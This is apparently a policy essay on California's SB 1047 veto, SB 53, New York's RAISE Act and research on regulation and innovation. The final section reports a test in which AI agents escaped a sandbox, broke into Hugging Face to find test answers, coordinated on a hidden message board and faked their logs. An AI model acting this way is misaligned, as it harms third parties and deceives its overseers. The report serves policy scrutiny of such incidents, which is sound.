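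The company could not shut down the stranger's copy, and the bill did not require it to. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and any copies "controlled by a developer", so the company would have had to turn off the copies on its own servers, but that would not have stopped the attack. A computing provider had to be able to cut off a customer only if that customer was using enough computing to train a covered model, and running a finished model takes far less. The final text did not outlaw open-weight models, although many critics said that its "kill switch" would. Liability was the main deterrent, and it would have weighed most on companies whose open models were both very large and dangerous once modified. Meta's Llama 3.1 was not covered because it used well under half the required compute.

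### What opponents said and how supporters answered

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and would shift, so the bill would cover startups as training became more expensive. Wiener replied that it did not apply to startups. Neither claim was quite right. A young company that had raised several hundred million dollars could well have trained a covered model. But a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can also afford an auditor and a few lawyers, and the agency could not have lowered the dollar amount to reach smaller firms.

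The startup incubator Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called this false because perjury requires a deliberate lie under oath. He was right about the law, but removing the perjury clause in August barely weakened the bill and should probably have happened sooner.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who built the ImageNet dataset, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and harm university research. Li had also co-founded a startup that Andreessen Horowitz backed. Supporters could point out that the bill placed no duty on universities, since none spends $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one. But academics mostly study models that companies give away, and they would have lost access to Meta's if the company had stopped publishing weights for fear of lawsuits,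 though nobody knows how likely that was.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, objected to regulating a technology instead of its applications. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The analogy works for ordinary uses of AI, but a model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack contributes most of the expertise the attack requires, while a motor contributes only a small part of what makes a bomb dangerous.

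Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill. In a public letter that August with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They noted that it created no licensing system and did not impose strict liability, which would have made companies liable even when they had been careful. Their letter is a good answer to people who described the bill as a ban, but a weaker answer to Li, since lawsuits can deter a developer even if it would probably win them.

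OpenAI mostly objected to the state acting at all. In its letter to Wiener, it argued that if states competed with the federal government for scarce experts, the country would have weaker and more fragmented protection against national security risks. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also wrote that the bill could slow innovation and drive away talent, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

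Wiener answered the same day that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision". His office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), also listed endorsements from national security figures, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center. Wiener added that leaving California would not help a company that still did business there. This is a strong reply to the threat to relocate, since customers in a state of nearly 40 million people are hard to give up. His response does not quite answer the point about expertise, because the state would have needed people who could judge audits and write guidance on biological weapons. Wiener said he too would prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one, and more than two years later it still has not.

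Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. After the August changes, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the legislature with adding flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if the legislature amended it. Its main complaint was that a new state division would issue detailed guidance, backed by penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. The company thought this was too rigid when researchers were still working out what good safety practice is.

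On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. News reports often treated the letter as an endorsement, which slightly overstates Anthropic's support.

Amodei thought the greatest benefit was making companies adopt a safety plan and tell the truth about it. Some companies had no plan, and nothing specifically stopped the others from misleading the public about their test results. He also liked the link between liability and the quality of the plan, because it rewarded companies for finding precautions that work and left the choice of precautions to them.

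Amodei still worried that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm had occurred, and that auditors might have to judge a standard as vague as "reasonable care". He also thought the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, but he expected the burden to be manageable for "companies like ours". He had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic already had most of the required procedures and rivals without them would have had to catch up. His letter is still useful evidence about cost, because Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill and had criticized the earlier version.

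Amodei also expected serious misuse of AI in cyberattacks or biology, perhaps within one to three years, and doubted Congress would act in time. He thought regulation at this stage should be as "clean" as possible, because burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes. He believed the bill drew so much opposition partly because its supporters understood this too late.

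### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He still rejected this bill, for two main reasons.

One of Governor Newsom's reasons for the veto was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous or more so. The debate over Biden's threshold had already shown that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. But this objection supports covering more models, so it is an odd reason to have no rule on the large ones. Acting on it would mean adding small biological or chemical models to the bill, and with them the small companies and university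 laboratories that the $100 million threshold was meant to spare.

Newsom's other reason was that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He complained that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection points toward lighter rules for harmless uses, but also toward new rules for hospitals, banks and employers that use AI, so the number of regulated businesses could easily grow. The objection is also weak for catastrophic risk, because the same model may summarize emails for one customer and help another with a cyberattack, and the developer cannot test a separate model for each. SB 1047 required one protocol covering the model's worst plausible uses, without a new safety case for each routine use.

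Together, Newsom's reasons support a law that covers more models and users but adjusts its demands to the risk, not the narrower law that most of the bill's industry opponents wanted. His better argument was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", roughly a study of what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. In 2024 there was little public evidence that any model could cause harm on the scale the bill addressed. But developers hold much of this evidence, and the vetoed bill would have made them publish some of it.

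In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi summarized most of the bill's safeguards as requiring developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That is a fair description of the safety protocol requirement, but it omits the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A governor could reasonably have accepted the disclosure rules and rejected the rest.

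### What the California report recommended

Newsom asked three scholars to help the state find another approach: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill, and none of its eight principles calls for a duty of care, a shutdown capability or a ban on risky releases. It recommended a policy of "trust but verify", which would require companies to disclose more and give outsiders the means to check what they disclose.

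They began with evidence that had emerged since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This evidence came from tests and company judgments rather than actual attacks, but it was the kind Newsom had asked for, and it arrived within eight months of the veto.

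The report then used a 2024 index, which scored 14 major developers on disclosure, to show what the public still could not see. The average score was 47% on the risks of their models, 31% on what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% on how people used the models after release. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more disclosure in all three areas, and on where training data came from, how companies protected model weights, and how they tested models before release.

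They also argued that disclosure would do little to hinder innovation. Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, and they can withhold real trade secrets or share them only with the government. The argument is convincing for test results that a company already has, but less so for usage data, which the developer of an open-weight model may not have. The report suggests collecting that data from the companies that host models instead.

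A developer can disclose only what it knows, so the report also called for outside testing. SB 1047 would have made each developer hire an auditor, but Bommasani and colleagues stressed researchers whom the developer does not pay, and who may find problems that a small contracted team would miss. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research or let the company ban people who do it, so the report recommended a legal "safe harbor", similar to the protection that people who look for security flaws in software sometimes have.

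Employees can see things that outside researchers cannot. Most existing whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The report suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of danger as well.

It also proposed a system for reporting harm after a model's release, like those for aircraft accidents and vaccine side effects. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and the list of reportable events would start short so that officials were not overwhelmed by trivial cases. The report acknowledged that many people fail to report even where it is mandatory, and that the federal cybersecurity agency expected its own incident program to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

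Bommasani and colleagues partly agreed with Newsom on the main question in his veto message. They advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as a simple first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. They also warned against relying on the usual measures of company size, such as employee numbers, since a fairly small firm like DeepSeek can build a very influential model. Tests of dangerous abilities and data on a model's real-world impact come closer to what regulators care about, but experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust.

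The report said much less about Newsom's other complaint, which concerned where models are used. It mentioned that a threshold could take account of use in areas such as hiring or health, but it treated calls for rules on particular uses as outside its scope. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which again identifies frontier models by the 10^26 operations used to train them.

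## What studies of earlier regulation show about innovation

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody could test the prediction that it would drive away talent and slow innovation. But economists have measured what happened after other rules took effect. Innovation or investment fell noticeably in two of the best-measured cases, Europe's data protection law and a set of French labor rules. Unlike the American proposals, which mostly cover a handful of very rich companies, those rules covered thousands of ordinary businesses.

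### Venture investment after Europe's data protection law

The European Union passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, lets people see and erase what a company holds about them, and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. It applies to any company that handles the data of EU residents, wherever the company is based.

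*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, examines how the European Union's privacy law affected startup funding. Using deals from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, it compares the change in Europe with the change in the United States and the rest of the world, to remove any boom or slump that affected everyone. European ventures got fewer deals and raised less money. Most of the drop came after the law took effect, not after it passed, and it was largest for new, data-related and consumer-facing companies. These are the companies a privacy law should hurt most, so the law probably caused much of the decline.

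The size of the drop in investment is much less certain. A 2018 draft reported 18% fewer deals, and the think tank ITIF (2018) summarized the result as a fall of more than 50% in the money invested. The research group DCI later publicized an analysis by Jia and Wagman that showed 26.1% fewer monthly deals and 33.8% less money per deal, which together would also cut the total roughly in half. When the journal version came out, AdExchanger reported a drop of 36% relative to startups elsewhere.

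The comparison could also overstate or understate the law's effect. If an investor moves $1 million from a startup in Berlin to one in Boston, the gap between Europe and America grows by $2 million, although startups worldwide have lost nothing overall. But American startups with European users had to comply too, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

The data ended about a year after the law took effect. A follow-up with data from 2014 to 2019, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors did fewer deals in the EU and moved toward ventures closer to home. They also joined more deals led by European investors, which made up for part of the loss. A later version of the paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans became less likely to lead a deal or to invest alone.

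### Apps that disappeared and apps that never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When GDPR took effect, over a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so the missing apps were not mostly junk. Developers can rarely tell in advance which app will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches also prevents some hits. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the value consumers got from the market by 32%. That figure does not account for any benefit from better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive,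 although that trend had already begun.

The main problem is that the study has no comparison group. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that apps outside the GDPR's reach are hard to find, since the law applies to developers everywhere. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that without such a group, the study probably overestimates how many apps the law removed, and that other changes in the Play Store may explain the exits better. For instance, if Google had cleared out old apps that spring, Janßen and colleagues would have counted those removals as an effect of the GDPR.

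Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and this evidence doesn't depend on the timing. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had quit. Even so, the responses make it hard to believe that the law had no effect, though the estimated fall of a third could still be too large.

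The lesson about unpredictable success applies to AI too, because nobody knows which startup will build something valuable. It is a good argument against rules that reach thousands of small developers, but a weaker one against a rule for companies that train frontier models, since few companies would enter that market anyway. The GDPR also reduced income, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A developer that has to publish a safety framework, by contrast, can still sell everything it sold before.

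### How a size threshold keeps firms small

In France, a company that hired its fiftieth employee had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. It also took on other duties, including minimum spending on training, according to *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (2021). French firms cluster just below 50 employees, but no such cluster appears in the United States.

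For example, suppose a firm with 49 workers makes a profit of €500,000, each additional worker would add €10,000, and the rules cost 2.6% of all profit once they apply. With 50 workers the firm would keep about €496,700, so hiring one more person would lower its profit. With 51 it would keep about €506,500, so hiring two would raise its profit, but only if the firm could find enough work for both.

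The 2.6% figure comes from *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, in which Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen examined whether the threshold also discouraged invention. They counted patents at French firms of different sizes (182,347 firms, according to IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*) and found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Because firms of that size might differ from others in many ways, they ran a better test using growth in demand from foreign markets where firms already sold. Firms usually invent more when this demand grows, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow.

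Aghion and colleagues used these patterns and an economic model to estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from larger firms innovating less, because the rules took a share of their gains from growing. The 5.7% estimate depends on the model much more than the drop near the threshold does.

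The damage was confined to minor inventions. As in the calculation above, a firm might drop an idea that would add one worker but would pursue one that would add fifty. Aghion and colleagues also caution that they estimated only the harm from the rules, not the benefits, and that a society that values job security very highly might still be better off with them.

### Whether AI developers would stay below $500 million

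California and New York reserve their heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Could a company hold back its growth to avoid them?

If the duties cost $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, it would need another $25 million in revenue, or 5% growth, to make up for crossing the threshold. A company that doubles its revenue every year grows by 5% in less than a month. A slow-growing company might hesitate for longer, but it is unlikely to be training frontier models. Unlike the cost of the French rules, this cost is mostly fixed, so it would not keep taking a share of later growth.

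Developers would have even less incentive to stay under the $1 billion threshold for research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. A developer planning to spend $1.1 billion would have to give up over $100 million of research to save $5 million.

Splitting the business into smaller companies would do little to avoid the heavier duties in New York either, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. A large group can therefore bring a small laboratory under those duties by buying it, though most of the likely buyers would already be covered.

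Developers have better reasons to stay below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, since a model whose training stops just short of it is almost as capable. A startup with little revenue has little to avoid, because crossing the threshold in New York mainly means publishing basic facts about the model and reporting serious incidents. The incentive is strongest for a rich software company that has never trained a frontier model, because its first one would bring all the duties at once. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts this sort of behavior in Europe, where high compliance costs encourage companies to avoid as much of the AI Act as they can while technically complying with it.

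All of this assumes that the rule imposes only a fairly small burden. If crossing $500 million meant waiting three months for permission to release each model, the threshold would matter much more.

### Evidence that rules can help innovation

In 1995, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that some regulations, such as environmental rules, can make companies more innovative, an idea that became known as the Porter hypothesis. They reasoned that managers overlook some worthwhile improvements, and that a rule that makes them look for a cleaner process may lead them to a cheaper one. If other countries later adopt similar rules, the companies that adapted first can also sell what they developed.

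Tests partly support the hypothesis. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American industries spent more on research after their costs of complying with environmental rules rose, but did not clearly patent more. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre studied Europe's carbon market in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016). The market covers only industrial sites above certain sizes, so they could compare covered companies with similar ones outside it. Covered companies produced up to 10% more low-carbon patents, and their other patenting did not fall. Unlike in the French case, a rule with a size threshold increased invention. However, a carbon price directly rewards one kind of invention, unlike a duty to publish documents.

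Even labor rules have mixed results. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation in American states after they made it harder to fire people. Employees may take more risks on a new idea if their employer cannot dismiss them once it succeeds. But other economists found that employment and productivity fell under the same state laws. When Spain relaxed a rule that applied above a certain firm size, innovation rose, which fits the French result.

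The case that safety rules help AI innovation still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Bommasani and colleagues hope that high safety standards will make American AI more competitive, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better safety documentation can reduce frontier developers' costs. Both ideas are plausible. A hospital, for example, may well be quicker to buy a model if it can read how the developer tested it. But nobody seems to have measured whether such disclosure increases sales, and if it increased them a lot, more companies would probably publish detailed test results without being legally required to.

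### What AI laws are supposed to cost

The most quoted figures come from Europe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could add up to €400,000 to the cost of some systems, or up to 17% of a system's total cost. For a frontier model that costs $1 billion, 17% would be $170 million, hundreds of times more than €400,000, so the percentage makes little sense for models of this size. It also dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final law.

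Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department drafted a rule much closer to the American proposals. Frontier developers would report every quarter, which the department expected to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company. That would cost each company about $33,000 a year at roughly $100 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California study he cites.

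Industry groups told the department that this was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm suggested between $570,000 and $815,500 per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Those estimates are only a rough check, since no chatbot has filed one of these reports. But he is right to distrust the official numbers. When federal auditors reviewed 200 paperwork estimates in 2018, they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

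Rinehart's other example, California's new privacy rules, shows that the number of companies a law covers can matter far more to its total cost than what each one has to do. The rules require risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal data could seriously threaten people's privacy. State-commissioned economists put the first-year cost at $6,768 per business, a fifth of the Commerce figure. But if all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do an assessment, the total would be $354 million, compared with about $500,000 for the whole federal reporting rule.

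California's official analyses of SB 53 estimate the state's costs but not what companies would pay. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the state's Justice Department to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, and estimated that planning a public computing cluster would cost $2.5 million. Its analysis covered the July 2025 version, which still required audits and sent incident reports to the attorney general. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the figures for the September version, which had dropped the audits and moved the reports to the emergency services office. The bill's sponsors called its requirements minimal compared with what developers already did voluntarily, which is consistent with the CSIS comparison of state bills.

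New York will bill large developers for the state's costs, but the RAISE Act doesn't specify an amount. If the state's office cost as much as California expected to spend on enforcement and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. Developers can also provide the information the act requires in a model card they publish anyway.

A much stricter plan would cost more. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed California ballot initiative to create a commission that would certify frontier companies every year and could delay some new capabilities. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would pay most of this, with annual charges of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. The office called it "uncertain" whether companies would respond by changing their research or investment in the state.

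### One compliance bill, several companies

Suppose a large developer assigns ten people to a disclosure law, at $400,000 each with overhead, and spends $1 million more on outside testers and lawyers. The $5 million total is deliberately high, about six times the largest figure anyone offered for the Commerce rule. The spending figures in the table are also assumptions.

| Company | Yearly spending | Compliance bill | Share |
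|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, counting all the work | $1 billion | $5 million | 0.5% |
| Large developer that already did four-fifths of it | $1 billion | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Startup training its own frontier model, with lighter duties | $200 million | $50,000 | 0.025% |
| Startup building on another company's model, not covered | $10 million | $0 | 0% |
| The same startup under a law without thresholds | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |

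The last row shows what critics fear, and their fear would be justified if a law treated everyone alike. With thresholds, the direct cost is trivial for everyone in the table. That cost has also shrunk relative to the cost of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists $2.1 million for GPT-3's training run and $41 million for GPT-4's, and quotes a forecast of around $1 billion for the frontier models of 2024. A $5 million program would have cost more than twice as much as training GPT-3, but only about 0.5% of the forecast for 2024 models.

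Delay could cost a developer much more than paperwork. If the large developer earns $1 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 30%, each month of delay costs it $25 million in revenue, five times its yearly compliance bill. Late releases would therefore be better evidence that a frontier rule hurts innovation than large legal departments would.

### Why California's experience since January 2026 is weak evidence

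SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers have kept releasing models since then, and investors have kept putting money into Californian AI companies. Both would probably have happened even if the law had done some harm, because demand for AI was growing so fast that a loss of a few percent would not be noticeable in the totals. Supporters therefore cannot use this as proof that the law did no harm. A bad year would also be poor evidence against the law, since interest rates or a fall in technology shares could easily cause one.

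Comparing California with Texas would not isolate SB 53's effect on innovation either, because a company in Austin with Californian customers has the same duties under the law as one in San Francisco. Janßen and colleagues had the same problem in studying the GDPR, and it is worse here because nearly all frontier developers sell everywhere.

Comparing companies by size would be better. Researchers could measure how long developers take to release a model after training it, before and after January 2026, and see whether the wait grew more for companies above $500 million in revenue than for those below. They could also follow companies as they cross that line, and check whether unusually many training runs stop just short of 10^26 operations, as French firms stop short of 50 employees. Outsiders' estimates of compute are too rough to check training runs this way, so the state would have to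 ask developers for the real numbers.

The United States has so few frontier developers that any such comparison can detect only a large effect. The best evidence of smaller effects would be the companies' own records of how many hours staff spent complying with the law and which releases it delayed.

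## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and incident reports

SB 53's first year was a good test of whether disclosure gives officials the information they need, though the law has been a poor test of whether frontier rules slow innovation. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His office promised "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025). Under the law, large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, and all frontier developers must report serious accidents to the state. In the summer of 2026, several companies revealed that models under test had broken into other organizations' systems. State officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known case.

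### Who owes what

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the text doesn't mention artificial training data or failed runs, which Ball and Ramakrishnan had asked about. The company must itself have used that much computing, so a software firm that adapts someone else's model for hospitals is not covered. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

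| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Transparency report for each new model | Seven basic facts | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | The same |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
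| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | Also none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation and no gag clauses | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but can't be fined under it, although an employee it punished for speaking up could still sue.

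### The framework and the transparency report

A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The ten also include the use of outside evaluators, but since the company only has to describe its approach, it could lawfully write that it uses none.

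The law requires the company to follow its published framework. The company can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The basic transparency report is a light burden. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card containing this information meets the requirement. Companies can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

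All these documents concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this using the usual thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition would probably exclude a huge attack by a hacker who used a model as an assistant and directed every step.

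### Incident reports and risks inside the company

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is a developer's loss of control of a frontier model that results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

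Only the deception category can apply before any harm is done. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's best model, the developer would not have to report it under this section until the theft injured someone or led to catastrophic damage. The whistleblower part of the same law uses a wider definition, which includes thefts that damage property without injuring anyone.

Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature an anonymized annual summary. It can also accept a federal reporting system in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict.

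Large developers must also send the office summaries, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Transparency reports cover only released models, and the legislative analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) points out that dangerous behavior may appear well before release. But a company can choose another "reasonable" schedule, and the public never sees the summaries.

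### Whistleblowers and penalties

The new whistleblower protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

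SB 53's whistleblower protection leaves out most engineers, as well as contractors, whom an earlier draft had included. The journalist Jason Winshell criticized these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), but "illusion" is too strong. California already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to fail to follow its own framework. Ordinary engineers are therefore protected when they report such a failure, but may not be when they report a danger the framework never addressed.

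Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties at least ten times as high, but in most cases only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's penalty applies even if nobody was hurt. The text does not specify whether a breach that lasts six months is one violation or many.

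### What the legislature dropped and what it borrowed

SB 53 never included SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown requirement or checks on cloud customers. An Assembly committee added audits to the bill in July 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), but they had been removed by September.

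The September amendments were meant to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommended changes each year. The amendments also limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The Senate accepted the final version by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

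Most of the remaining requirements were already common practice. The law's findings state that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on July 7, 2025, had proposed much the same disclosure rules for the largest developers as an interim step, because agreed safety standards could take "months to years". According to a Plushcap summary, the proposal included a published framework with redactions and a system card for each model, both of which are in SB 53. PPC Land reports that the suggested thresholds were about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending.

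Two days after Anthropic's proposal, Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 from a narrower bill into a transparency law. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Senator Scott Wiener, 2025), he credited the governor's working group, whose "trust but verify" principle Bommasani and colleagues had set out in June. Two days is too short for the proposal to have been the source of the amendments, unless the two sides had already been talking. More likely, everyone was drawing on the same company practices. Unlike the proposal, the final law has no spending threshold, so it spares well-funded laboratories without a product the heavier duties. Ball had pointed out this gap in revenue thresholds.

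### The first alleged violation

In February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them.

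OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company had explained in the model's safety report that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to operate autonomously over long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

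The Midas Project has the stronger argument in that exchange. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If OpenAI's explanation changed what the framework required, the company also had to publish the modified version with a justification. A court would still have to decide what the original sentence meant, based only on the company's own drafting. Such a dispute gives every developer a reason to make its future commitments vaguer.

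The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### When models under test broke into real systems

A harder case for the reporting duty arose that summer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, run with the filters that normally stop cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They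 then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on July 16. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test and announced the link. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, which the San Francisco news site Mission Local summarized. About 1,200 agents, copies of a model working on their own, had found a hidden message board where they left notes for one another. About 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their activity logs.

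At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about three of the four categories. Nobody died or was injured, whether from the theft of a frontier model's weights or otherwise, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

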